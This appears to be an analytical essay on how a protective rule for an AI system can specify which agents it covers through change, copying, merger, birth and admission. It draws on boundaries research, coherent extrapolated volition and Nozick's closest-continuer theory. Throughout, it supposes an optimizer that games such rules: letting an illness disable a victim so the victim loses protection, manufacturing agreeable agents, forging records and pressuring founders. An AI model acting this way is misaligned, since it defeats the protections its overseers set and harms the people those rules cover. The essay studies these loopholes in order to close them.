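# Protecting a founding group of agents and their successors: how to specify continuers, descendants and newcomers

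## The problem of saying whom a protective rule covers

A protective rule forbids an AI system to harm certain agents. Its designer must specify what counts as harm and which agents the rule covers. The second task seems easy when the system starts, because the designer can point to the agents that exist then. It gets harder as those agents change, copy themselves, merge, have offspring and meet agents from elsewhere.

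An optimizer is a system that pursues an objective as far as its constraints allow, including by changing who the constraints cover. Suppose its designers forbid it to harm "the agents" when there are five of them. A century later, one has lost nearly all its early memories and holds different values. Another runs as two copies, each sure that it is the original. Two more have merged into a single mind, the fifth has a child, and a stranger has arrived whom everyone likes. The order as written does not settle which of these the optimizer is still forbidden to harm, and an optimizer that would gain from a particular reading has had a hundred years to create circumstances that favor that reading.

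### Boundaries as a safety concept

One line of work in AI safety approaches protection through boundaries, a usage that comes from Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), Critch described a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, and whose location is not just a matter of that system's opinion. His examples include cell membranes, human skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders.

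Later that year he gave the picture a mathematical form in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch treats the world as a chain of states, each depending only on the one before. He splits every state into an environment E, an interior V, and a boundary with two parts: an active part A, through which the interior acts outward, and a passive part P, through which the environment reaches the interior. Statisticians call a layer of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest a Markov blanket, and Critch's boundary is an approximate one with a direction added. Inward leakage, which he calls infiltration, is the following quantity, aggregated over time:

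I( V(t+1), A(t+1) ; E(t) | V(t), A(t), P(t) )

Infiltration is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much one can learn from the environment's present state about the system's next interior state and next action, given its present interior, action and perception. When it is zero, outside influences reach the system only through its perception. Exfiltration is the corresponding measure of outward leakage. Critch also requires the interior and boundary together to make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

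Many boundary crossings are not violations. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision process keeps running throughout and chooses to open the membrane, material crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Lakin and davidad's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) gives the example of a patient who consents to surgery to remove a tumour, and an overzealous protector that would stop the surgeon because the blade breaks the skin. The usual safety proposal is therefore that an AI system should not cross an agent's boundary without that agent's consent.

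Critch's interest in boundaries began in bargaining theory. Standard solutions to bargaining problems, including John Nash's, need a disagreement point, the level of utility that each party falls back on if talks fail. In practice, one party can often worsen the other's fallback during the talks, for instance by making threats, so the point does not stay fixed. A boundary that holds gives each party a fallback it can rely on. Critch came to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and he thinks that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether boundaries around bodies, minds and territories hold.

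David Dalrymple (davidad), who was then directing Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA, wanted something closer to a specification. He said he wanted to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. For the last of these, he suggested using boundaries to locate the humans in an AI system's model of the world, then defining a cooperative game with those humans as players, even if the system could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. He thought Critch's fuller idea of "boundary protocols", which would cover cases like the surgeon's, would be strictly better than his own version, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

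A right against boundary crossing would forbid less than one might hope. Chris Lakin, who has collected and promoted this work, proposed in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* that the safety of agents might largely consist in keeping their boundaries intact. A commenter replied with a list of awkward cases. davidad answered that sealing someone's house in concrete with the person inside probably crosses a boundary, that destroying all of a person's food sources almost surely does not, and that withholding a cure from a dying person definitely does not. He answered "maybe" for advertising and called it a weak point of the concept. To handle the food case, he proposed adding a handful of positive goals, such as clean water and sustenance. Another commenter, Cederborg, objected that a clever AI could hurt a man named Steve without touching his boundary, by creating minds that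 Steve cares about and hurting them. Cederborg's own requirement would give each person a say over any preferences an AI adopts about that person.

These are serious objections, and the Cederborg case in particular seems hard to fix. But they concern what the protection contains, and answering them all perfectly would still not settle whom it covers. Critch's definition picks out one interior, one boundary and one environment, and gives conditions under which that arrangement persists. Copying the system produces two interiors, each with a boundary that meets every condition, and the definition does not extend to the second whatever protection the first had. Births raise a similar difficulty. A commenter on the Lakin and davidad dialogue asked when a fetus or baby gets a boundary of its own, and suspected that the answer depends partly on preference, as with property lines and municipal borders.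 If so, measuring information flow cannot supply the answer, and somebody has to write it into the rule.

### The state of the work in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have added it since. Critch's index to the *«Boundaries» Sequence* lists four planned posts, the last on existential risk. The second instalment of the third part appeared in December 2022, and a June 2026 copy of his list of posts shows no further instalment. His February 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, is instead about which moral verdicts a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on if they were all trying to give the same answer. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, set up an index page for the topic and last edited its text in July 2024.

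Safeguarded AI has also moved away from the idea. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models had improved faster than davidad expected, so the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems and focused on a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. That account does not use the word "boundaries". The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that by mid-2026 davidad had left and Nora Ammann was leading the programme. Davidad had also given up the assumption behind his earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely.

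Davidad has changed his mind about more than strategy. In January 2026, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he and Vals discussed which values independent minds would come to share. Davidad expected them to agree on non-coercion but doubted that all would accept "one human, one vote", because individuals are hard to identify in general. He said that treating individuals as having no overlap is an important approximation for many purposes, but that value and meaning come from the overlap. He also thought people should regard AI agents as having morally relevant experiences while their processing occurs, but not as individuals over time who need rights as humans or animals do.

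That last view challenges any rule that tracks agents through time. If it is right, a designer who puts an AI system on a protected list has nothing to track from one year to the next. The problem remains for humans, and for any artificial agent whose designers want it to count as one individual over time. An approximation can still be good enough for writing a rule, provided the rule specifies what happens where the approximation fails, mostly at copying and merger.

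### Snapshot, tracking and hybrid rules

In January 2023 davidad described his favourite target for an AI system as to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", a phrase that Lakin preserved in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023). The word "existing" could refer to the day the system starts or to each moment as it comes. The first reading gives a snapshot rule, which protects exactly the agents existing at one stated time. The second gives a tracking rule, which protects whichever agents fit a description at a given moment. A hybrid rule fixes a starting list and extends protection from it through stated relations, such as being a later stage or a child of someone on the list. Neither Critch nor davidad uses this classification, which sorts the possible meanings of a phrase like davidad's.

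The case for a hybrid rule rests on the failures of the other two. A snapshot leaves out every child born and every copy made after the stated date. Even the original agents are not securely protected, because someone must still decide whether a much-altered agent is the one that existed on that date. A tracking rule covers successors, but it lets the optimizer change who fits the description. Suppose the description is "any agent able to make its own decisions". On davidad's answers, withholding a cure crosses no boundary, so the optimizer may let an illness run until its victim can no longer decide anything. The victim then no longer fits the description, and the rule stops protecting it. The optimizer can also manufacture agents that fit the description and will vote as it wishes. Under a hybrid rule, the sick agent stays on the list because its place depends on its history, not its present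 abilities. The manufactured agents stay off unless they stand in one of the stated relations to someone already on the list.

One can write a hybrid rule as a starting list plus an update rule. Let L(0) be the list of founders, the agents protected at the outset. At each later step an event may occur, and the update rule U turns the old list into the new one:

L(t+1) = U( L(t), event at t )

Who is covered at any date then follows from the starting list and the sequence of events since. Choosing the founders is a separate problem, which also arises for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. The update rule has to handle five kinds of event.

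| Event | Example | What the update rule must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a founder | A's memories and values alter over decades | Whether the later agent is still A |
| Copying | A becomes two agents with the same memories | Whether one, both or neither takes A's place |
| Merger | B and C become a single agent | Whether the result holds the place of B, of C or of both |
| Birth | D and E produce a new agent | Whether, and from when, the child has protection |
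| Admission | An agent from outside asks to join | Whose consent suffices |

A continuer is a later agent whose character was caused by an earlier agent's and resembles it enough for the two to be candidates for being the same agent. The table's first two events raise the question of which continuers count. Robert Nozick's closest-continuer criterion offers one answer, that the earlier agent is whichever later agent continues it most closely, provided it does so closely enough. A descendant is a new agent, such as an ordinary child, that one or more covered agents produce and that is not a continuer of any of them. A line consists of a founder and all its continuers, copies and descendants. A newcomer comes from outside every line and enters with the consent of those the rule already covers.

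Under a hybrid rule, the optimizer may still be able to influence who is on the list by making copies, encouraging births, nudging a founder's character or pressuring those whose consent a newcomer needs. But the rule limits entry to a few routes, and the designer can set separate conditions on each, instead of relying on a single description that the optimizer could exploit in many ways. The drawback is that the rule depends on records. Two agents with identical present features may differ in whether the rule covers them, and only their histories show which one is covered. An optimizer that can forge those histories can therefore falsify the list.

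### Non-interference rights and shares

An agent on the list can have two kinds of claim. A non-interference right is a claim not to be killed, altered or intruded upon, and each holder still has it in full when the list grows. A share is a divisible claim, such as a vote or a portion of resources, so each holder's share gets smaller as agents are added.

The earlier proposals include both non-interference rights and shares. Critch's protected fallback is close to a non-interference right, because it is what each party keeps when there is no deal. So are davidad's injunctions against harm and against disrespect for autonomy. His injunction against exclusion from cooperation involves shares, because the number of players in a cooperative game affects what each can expect. The clean water and sustenance he wanted to add are also shares, because they are divisible, even though people need them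 to survive. His later doubt about "one human, one vote" is a much bigger problem for shares than for rights. A vote count must settle whether a pair of overlapping minds is one agent or two, while a rule against killing can tolerate some vagueness about this because it can forbid killing either.

Suppose there are five founders, A, B, C, D and E, who may be humans, AI systems or anything else the designer chose to protect. Each has a full non-interference right and one share, which is one-fifth of the votes and of the common resources. A then makes one copy of itself, and the update rule treats the copy exactly as it treats a founder. The copy gets its own non-interference right, which leaves the other founders' rights as complete as before. It also gets a share, so B, C, D and E each drop from one-fifth to one-sixth of the votes and resources, although they had no part in the copying, while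 A and its copy together hold one-third.

Extending rights to more agents has a smaller downside, but it still restricts what the optimizer and the others may do. The optimizer must leave each additional holder alone, so A could prevent it from building somewhere by placing copies of itself there. The protection of each existing holder stays intact.

Even the number of agents in the example depends on how one draws boundaries. Physically, A and its copy are two systems with two boundaries. Critch points out that an agent reasoning by functional decision theory, which treats a decision as settling the output of every system running the same function, would draw its boundary around all those systems and regard them together as itself. On that view, A is still one agent and B has lost nothing, at least until the copies begin to differ. A non-interference right can protect both bodies under either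 count, but if the rule assigns shares, whether A's line holds a fifth of the total or a third depends on the count.

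## Fixing the starting list

Before the system starts, the designer of a hybrid rule must decide which agents are founders, as of what date, and how each entry on the list identifies its agent. Few people have discussed these choices for protective rules, but many have argued about them for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which also needs a starting population. Most of those arguments apply to protective rules too.

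### How CEV uses its population

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would ask for if he knew the facts, and "extrapolation" for working it out. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would do this for everyone. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where the results agree.

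Agreement here differs from a majority vote. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted blocking an outcome to take less agreement than bringing one about. He meant CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that could replace itself if extrapolated humanity preferred something else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site covering Yudkowsky's alignment ideas, adds that CEV is far too difficult a target for anyone's first advanced AI.

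Each member of CEV's population has a share of the total weight, which shrinks as the population grows. Yudkowsky declined to add non-interference rights. When a questioner worried that an extrapolated majority might coerce a minority, he answered that writing a bill of rights into the initial dynamic would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would write such a bill into whatever came next. A protective rule instead fixes some rights at the outset, at the risk of getting them wrong. His arguments about the population therefore need some care when applied to a protective rule, since a reason to deny an agent a vote may not be a reason to leave it unprotected.

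### Who goes on the list

CEV's population is all humans now alive. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, people could be mistaken in thinking that mammals matter morally, and including them would make that mistake hard to undo. If mammals are left out, humans who would come to care about them on reflection would still have the AI look after them. Second, extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Third, people who do not care about animals would object to a design that settled the matter in advance, when those who do care could use some of their own influence on animals' behalf.

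Arbital acknowledges that the first two reasons would equally support a population made up only of contributors to the project. Contributors could also be mistaken about the value of extrapolating everyone else, and might also find something horrible in the result. The case for including everyone alive therefore depends mostly on the third reason. It relies on a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it. Arbital treats "everyone alive" as the Schelling point for those who can support the project, let it pass or get angry about it. Non-human mammals can do none of these things, and neither can sapient beings elsewhere in the universe, many of whom might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's. The dead are a harder case, since their wishes would resemble those of the living and some of them, such as the mathematician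 I. J. Good, contributed to the work. Arbital leaves them out because they have no part in present politics, and because living people who think it fair can add them later.

Young children, uncontacted tribes and cryonics patients have no political power either, yet Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people is more of a "jerk" thing to do than ignoring dead ones, that these people will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. These are decent reasons, but some also apply to a dog, which will be alive for at least part of that future and whose owner may well take offence. The case for excluding dogs therefore has to rest on the simplicity of the boundary, which helps only if people already agree that living humans are the natural group.

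A commenter on the same page denied that they would agree. In the commenter's example, Alice wants equal weight for every living person. Bob wants to include every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence. Dennis would include all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to future generations. The commenter thought none of these was a strong Schelling point. The commenter argued that if the purpose is to stop people fighting over the AI, the natural method would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect, whereas equal weights would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to do so. The commenter also argued that a much richer world would not end the dispute, because many people have wishes about how the whole world goes, and those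 wishes compete for resources. Someone replied by pointing to Arbital's sections on whom to include, but doubted that they would satisfy the commenter.

The commenter seems right about shares. Carol gives up most of her influence if everyone alive gets an equal vote, but she gives up very little if the AI may not kill anyone, so the dispute is much milder for non-interference rights. The case against including mammals is also weaker for these rights. The risk that an animal might vote for something dreadful doesn't justify letting an optimizer kill it, and the prospect that reflective humans will add mammals later doesn't help a mammal that dies before then. A designer can therefore use a longer list for rights than for shares. The list still needs a limit, since a full right for every insect would stop the optimizer from ploughing a field.

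A small group can also matter out of proportion to its numbers. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes, a bargaining model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that model, if talks fail, each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Setting the value of the best outcome at 1 and of nothing at 0, failed talks are worth the following to everyone else:

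0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is worse than nothing, so the other 99% would be better off giving up every resource in exchange for a promise not to be harmed. Yudkowsky agreed that this is enough reason not to bargain from that starting point. Non-interference rights give such people no comparable leverage, because being on the list entitles them only to freedom from interference.

Arbital also proposes a safeguard for contributors who fear what everyone else might want, for instance that 90% of humanity would, even on reflection, approve of keeping artificial people as slaves. The AI first extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by contribution, and lets them approve or reject the first result without amending it. If they reject it, the AI runs the process again, discarding whatever parts of people's decision-making would disregard others if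 given unchecked power. If the contributors reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

For a protective rule, the useful part of this is that one group can check a list without being the only people on it. The fallback of removing protection from agents that become ruthless would be dangerous, because an optimizer trying to get an agent off the list would have a reason to make that agent ruthless.

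### As of what date

"Everyone alive" doesn't refer to a definite group until the designer specifies a date. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, objects that people can manipulate who is alive on that date, for example by working to extend the lives only of those whose values they like. He also thinks it is morally irrelevant luck that one person died shortly before the date and another will be born shortly after it, and he worries about injustice to future people.

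In Hubinger's remedy, the AI first runs CEV on whoever is alive, solely to settle which possible minds count as human. It then runs CEV on that whole class to decide what to do. Hubinger allows that ordinary CEV might reach the same result if everyone came to think this way, but says that locking in the order removes some of the incentive to tamper with the population. He does not think the question matters much for present-day alignment, and would mostly leave it to future humans and AIs.

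The remedy works to the extent that the first stage gives the same result whoever takes part. Suppose A, B and C kill D and E before the count. If the survivors would still, on reflection, define the class broadly enough to include minds like D's and E's, the killings gain them nothing at the second stage. If they would define it narrowly, the killings succeed more completely than they would without the remedy, because the class then excludes every mind of that kind. The remedy therefore suits people who disagree about values but agree about who counts. It helps much less when they disagree about who counts, which is the case a designer of a protective list should worry about most.

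One commenter replied that the AI should settle membership as part of the ordinary extrapolation, starting with roughly all living humans above some level of development and letting that set grow or shrink as its members would wish. The commenter argued that a separate procedure fixed in advance gives any faction that dislikes it an extra reason to seize power first. Yudkowsky had similarly proposed in 2004 to start with the billions then alive and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He recognised the danger of letting the set shrink, since if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even on reflection, they might rewrite the procedure to include only themselves.

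A protective rule can avoid this danger by allowing members to add agents but never to remove them. The designer then cannot correct a mistaken inclusion. This is probably tolerable for non-interference rights, since a mistaken entry mostly means that the optimizer leaves alone something it could have used. It is less tolerable for shares, because the mistake permanently dilutes everyone else's share.

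Another commenter suggested basing CEV on the people alive at a specific timestamp. The commenter pointed out that war and murder already change who is alive, and that evil people already have incentives to use them. A fixed date may also be necessary for the calculation to finish, because people keep being born, maturing and dying while it runs. A timestamp stops an optimizer from changing the list afterwards, unless the optimizer can falsify the records. But it doesn't prevent changes made beforehand, and if the designers announce a future date, everyone will know how long they have to manipulate the population.

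If the cutoff date is in the past, nobody can rush to multiply before it. Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* is a short story about a villain who plans to swamp CEV with copies of himself. In the discussion under it, one commenter suggested using the population of about the year 2000, but noted that this gives more weight to groups that reproduced successfully between 1900 and 2000, so perhaps 1900 would be fairer. The same argument applies to 1900 and to any earlier date. If every population reflects somebody's success at multiplying, it is not obvious why the villain's success should be less legitimate.

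Gunnar Zarncke answered that the villain did it intentionally. Another commenter, Jiro, replied that groups have also intentionally shrunk their rivals by mass murder, and nobody proposes adding a few million Carthaginians to make up for what Rome did. Jiro asked why a population increased by uploading should be unacceptable if one reduced by murder is acceptable. Zarncke then narrowed the test to acts intended to influence CEV itself, which Rome's were not. He compared this to inheritance, where an heir who kills another heir after the testator's death usually forfeits his share, but one who did so before the death keeps it if the will makes no exception. He also thought that societies in effect stop holding very old crimes against anyone.

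Under the narrower test, the regress can stop, because nobody could set out to manipulate CEV's population before the idea of CEV existed. Another commenter, Alexandros, suggested fixing the population as of the idea's introduction, which was in 2004. Moving the date back to 1900 would not remove any more deliberate manipulation.

Using the date also seems better than judging each person's intentions. The same discussion describes a scientist who has never heard of CEV and who copies himself into trillions of branches, each testing a hypothesis, just as the count takes place. He doesn't mean to cheat, but his copies swamp the population as effectively as the villain's do. A 2004 date excludes them without anyone having to examine his motives.

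The drawback of backdating is that, by late 2026, a list dated to May 2004 would contain nobody under twenty-two. That would be disastrous under a snapshot rule, but a hybrid rule can cover the missing people by descent. Anyone born after the date had a mother who was alive at the birth. If she was also born after the date, the same is true of her own mother, and tracing the mothers back must eventually lead to a woman who was alive on the date, and so a founder. Therefore, if protection passes in full to descendants, backdating deprives no living human of a non-interference right.

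Shares are harder to settle. Suppose one family had two members in 1900 and eight in 2000, while another had two at both dates. A list dated 2000 that gives everyone an equal share gives the first family 80% of the total. A list dated 1900 that gives each founder an equal share, to be divided among their successors, gives that family 50%. Neither figure is obviously the fair one. The regress is therefore a real difficulty for shares but a small one for rights. A designer could reasonably use an early date for both and negotiate the division of shares separately.

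### How an entry picks out its agent

An entry for an individual has to identify exactly one agent. A description of the agent's character would have the same weakness as a tracking rule, since the optimizer could change who fits it. A better entry identifies the agent by its place in the world on the list's date, for example as the mind running in a particular body or on a particular machine. Later events can't change which agent that was.

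Nobody can write such entries by hand for billions of people, some of whom appear in no register. The designer will need a general phrase, such as "every human alive at the timestamp", and a definition of "human" to go with it. Dai pointed out that the difficulty of the definition depends on its job. Separating existing humans from existing non-humans is one task. Picking out all human minds from the space of possible minds, as Hubinger's second stage requires, is a much harder one, and Dai did not see how to do it. The candidate he considered was to choose a prototype human mind and count as human every mind close enough to it. With a prototype p, a measure of distance d and a radius r, a mind x is human when:

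d(x, p) ≤ r

Whoever chooses the prototype p controls who is included. Suppose the radius is 2 and a single trait, on a scale from 0 to 10, describes the five founders, with A at 1, B at 2, C at 3, D at 8 and E at 9. A designer who picks a prototype at 2 includes A, B and C. One who picks 8.5 includes D and E. Each could sincerely describe the result as the class of minds like the typical one. Dai concluded that designers who are free to pick any prototype can get whatever volition of "humanity" they like, and might as well have the AI extrapolate only themselves.

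Dai noted that averaging over existing humans again allows manipulation by copying, though it looks more neutral. The average of the five founders is 4.6, and a radius of 4.5 around it includes all of them. E could shift that average toward itself by making identical copies of itself before the designer calculates it.

| Copies of E | Average | Range counted as human | Founders outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
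| 0 | 4.60 | 0.10 to 9.10 | None |
| 2 | 5.86 | 1.36 to 10.36 | A |
| 4 | 6.56 | 2.06 to 11.06 | A, B |
| 10 | 7.53 | 3.03 to 12.03 | A, B, C |

Ten copies are enough to put three of the five founders outside the class, although E has done nothing to them directly. The numbers are invented, and real minds differ in far more than one respect. But any prototype that depends on an average will shift towards whoever multiplies fastest.

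Another suggestion in the same discussion was to find the humans at the edges of the existing range and include every mind between them. On this scale the range would run from 1 to 9. E's copies would not affect it, but killing A would move its start to 2. Its proposer admitted that the method was still vulnerable to killing. It is also vulnerable to the creation of a single extreme agent. If the scale continued past 10 and somebody created a mind at 30 that counted as human, the range would more than triple in width.

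Choosing what the distance measures is also a problem. MugaSofer, another commenter, observed that every possible human mind has a counterpart with exactly the opposite preferences. If the measure ignores preferences, the class contains both minds, and their wishes would tend to cancel out in a procedure like CEV. A measure that includes preferences lets its designer decide which preferences count as human.

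Yudkowsky measured this kind of discretion in bits. As a fallback in case CEV went wrong, he was willing to consider extrapolating an idealised generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, which is effectively a prototype. He thought designers who searched the options for one that suited them would be gerrymandering. He would allow them three tries, which he equated with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3 is about 1.6). He advised extreme reluctance about trying sixteen, which would be 4 bits. By the same measure, choosing the list's date from any day in a century gives a designer about 15 bits, although neighbouring days produce almost the same list. Setting a hundred yes-or-no features of a prototype gives 100 bits.

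A designer who picks names one at a time has even more discretion by this count, at one bit per candidate. But a list of names lets other people see how the designer used that discretion. Anyone can check whether D is on a list, but to learn that a prototype excludes D, they would have to measure D's distance from the prototype and trust the measure. A designer who commits to listing every human alive at the date gives up nearly all of that discretion.

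A protective rule can combine the two methods by using the definition once, to build the list. The designer applies "human" only to creatures that exist at the timestamp and records a pointer to each one, and the rule relies only on the pointers from then on. Possible minds need no entries, because an optimizer cannot kill someone who never exists. The designer can individually include borderline cases, such as a fetus or a cryonics patient, with little effect on anyone else's non-interference rights. Any artificial founders also get pointers. Each pointer identifies a founder as of the timestamp, so finding that founder a century later depends on what counts as continuing them.

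## Deciding who continues a founder: the closest-continuer criterion

A century after the list's date, several agents may have some claim to be founder A, or none may. The update rule must therefore specify which agent, if any, continues A. *Personal Identity through Time* (1981), part of the philosopher Robert Nozick's book *Philosophical Explanations*, proposes a method that he meant to apply to anything that lasts through time, including people, ships and clubs.

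### The procedure

Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, laid out Nozick's closest-continuer criterion as a decision tree. For founder A, the steps are roughly these:

1. Collect every later agent that might be A.
2. Drop any whose character does not come causally from A's.
3. Score the rest for closeness to A.
4. Drop any that score below a minimum.
5. If one remaining agent scores clearly higher than the others, it is A. If the top scores tie, or nobody remains, A no longer exists.

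The causal test excludes coincidences. Nozick imagines that, as you die, molecules elsewhere happen to come together as a replica of your brain in a healthier body. The replica seems to remember your life, but it isn't you, because nothing about you caused it to be the way it is. Noonan (2003), in *Personal Identity*, states the requirement as a counterfactual, that the later stage would have been different if the earlier one had been. The test doesn't require unbroken existence. When a repairer takes a watch apart and reassembles it, the customer gets the same watch back, although for a while there was no watch. Similarly, an AI system shut down and restarted from its saved state a year later can pass the test.

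The minimum closeness score prevents a thing's remains from counting as its continuer. The ash of a burned ship comes causally from the ship, but it is not nearly close enough to be that ship. Nozick thought that how close a continuer must be, and which properties count toward closeness, depend on the kind of thing.

Comparing scores matters when several candidates get this far. If a machine measures your body and builds an exact duplicate while you carry on as before, you are the closest continuer and the duplicate is somebody else. If you are dying and surgeons move your brain into a new body, Nozick would say you survive there, since nothing continues you more closely. He was inclined to say the same if the pattern in your brain were transferred to a blank brain without moving any matter.

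Nozick was less sure how much closer than its rivals the closest continuer must be. Suppose that half a brain can carry a person's full psychology. A patient who loses one half survives in the old body, and a patient whose half-brain goes into a new body while the rest dies survives in the new one. If one half goes into a new body and the other lives on in the old one, the person in the old body seems closer to the original. Nozick hesitated over this result, and suggested that a continuer may have to "decisively beat out the competition".

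Nozick gave no formula, but he allowed that closeness might be a weighted sum. If s₁(y), s₂(y) and so on measure how far a later agent y matches A in each respect, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, then:

C(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + …

An agent y causally derived from A is A when its score C(y) is at least the minimum θ and at least m higher than the score of every other agent causally derived from A.

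To be identical with A, a later agent must be A's closest continuer, and A must also be its closest predecessor. The second condition matters when agents merge. If B and C become one mind that derives more from B, the merged mind may be the closest continuer of both, but only B is its closest predecessor, so only B can be identical with it.

### The Vienna Circle and the ship of Theseus

Nozick's favourite illustration was the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria and Germany. In his partly fictional version, which Noonan recounts, the Circle has twenty members, and three of them reach Istanbul and keep meeting. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead and announce that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine other members reached the United States and have been meeting there throughout. They accept that the American group is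 the Vienna Circle and that theirs was an offshoot.

This seems the right thing for them to say. Yet the Istanbul group and its descent from the original Circle did not change between 1943 and 1945. Its members only learned that a closer continuer existed. If the nine had died, the three would have been correct that they were the Circle.

The ship of Theseus puzzle has the same structure but a less obvious winner. Workers replace the ship's planks one by one until none of the originals remain, while somebody stores the discarded planks and builds a second ship from them. The repaired ship has an unbroken history, and the rebuilt one has the original material. If those count equally, Nozick's procedure yields a tie and neither ship is the original, although either would have been if it had existed alone. Noonan and Baber (2024), in *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival*, think most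 of us would favour the repaired ship. Woike and colleagues cite an experiment with living organisms instead of ships, in which adults and children as young as seven made the corresponding choice.

Nozick suspected that the concept of a ship may not be precise enough to rank the two ships. If so, people can decide which to call the original without great harm. He noted that we are unwilling to treat our own survival as something we can decide this way.

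A tie between persons is therefore much harder to accept. If A divides into two equally close continuers, each would have been A if the other had not existed, yet A no longer exists. They can't both be A, because identity is transitive and they would then be the same agent as each other. Nozick did not think such a division was as bad as death. Cooper (2008) explains in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* that, for Nozick, A may view its future through "Platonic glasses", treating the two continuers as the best available realisation of its own survival and caring about them accordingly.

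Derek Parfit, who argued that identity is not what matters in survival, regarded this as wishful thinking. He allowed that it might be practically rational for A to think this way, but not theoretically rational. Cooper defends Nozick using Nozick's later account of rational belief, which counts what a belief symbolises for the believer as well as its credibility. Even if that defence succeeds, it concerns only the attitude A may take beforehand. A protective rule has to deal with the two agents afterwards, and the literal verdict leaves A's place on the list empty and protects neither of them.

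### What the theory leaves open

Nozick's theory does not specify which properties count towards closeness or how much each one counts. He called it a schema to be filled in with such details, and those details can determine who continues the founder.

Suppose that after a century, two agents derive from A. P runs on A's original hardware and has most of A's memories, but its values have drifted. Q is a copy on new hardware, with all of A's memories and nearly the same values. On a scale from 0 to 1, P matches A by 0.9 in memory, 0.6 in values and 1 in hardware, while Q matches A by 1 in memory, 0.9 in values and 0 in hardware. The minimum score is 0.6 and the required lead is 0.05.

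| Weights (memory, values, hardware) | P's score | Q's score | Who is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Neither, because P's lead is too small |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.86 | Q |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.57 | P |

One could defend any of these weightings, and small differences between them can change the answer.

Nozick thought that each person's own choice of dimensions and weights helps determine that person's identity, so two people could answer the same case differently and both be right about themselves. Cooper stresses the contrast with the case of ships, where we supply the weights.

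A person who chooses their own weights can also change them. Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, imagines a Jewish man under Nazi rule who can save his family's passports only by convincing officials that he is a Nazi. He can't lie convincingly, so he makes himself a sincere Nazi. He no longer identifies with his religion or family, yet by his new standards he may still count as the same person. Barrette objects that the theory then seems to let a person survive any change, and proposes that only changes that preserve or increase value should preserve the self. This would be alarming in a protective rule, because the optimizer would have to judge whether a founder had changed for the better before deciding whether the founder was still protected, though it may be a reasonable ideal for a person reflecting on their life.

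The designer also has to choose which earlier stage of A the system uses for comparison. Nozick described several ways to trace an entity. One looks at each step for the closest continuer of the stage just before, and another always compares with the original. Suppose that A in each decade is 95% close to A in the decade before, that the losses multiply, and that the minimum closeness is 0.6. A passes every step-by-step comparison and can go on doing so forever. But after ten decades, its closeness to the original is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599, so it fails the comparison with the original.

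Comparison with the original also allows what Nozick called "considerable hopping". If somebody restarts a perfect backup of A from the list's date, the backup scores 1 and displaces the A that has been alive all along. Nozick considered a compromise that traces continuers step by step and, if a stage has no close enough continuer, goes back to the latest stage that still has one. For an artificial founder, this would let a backup take over only after the running version was lost.

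Temporary overlap between candidates raises another problem. Suppose surgeons move half of an ill person's brain into a new body, and the old body lives for another hour with the other half. If the old body had died at once, the person would have survived in the new one. But during that hour the old body holds the closest continuer, so the simple procedure implies that the person dies with it. Nozick thought it unfair for someone to be "doomed by an echo of his former self". He therefore considered what Noonan calls the global version of the theory, which compares longer stretches of each candidate's life and favours candidates that last. But Nozick thought that if the old body lived for three years, it would surely be the person, and the duplicate would not suddenly become that person when the old body died. He did not say exactly when, between an hour and three years, the answer changes.

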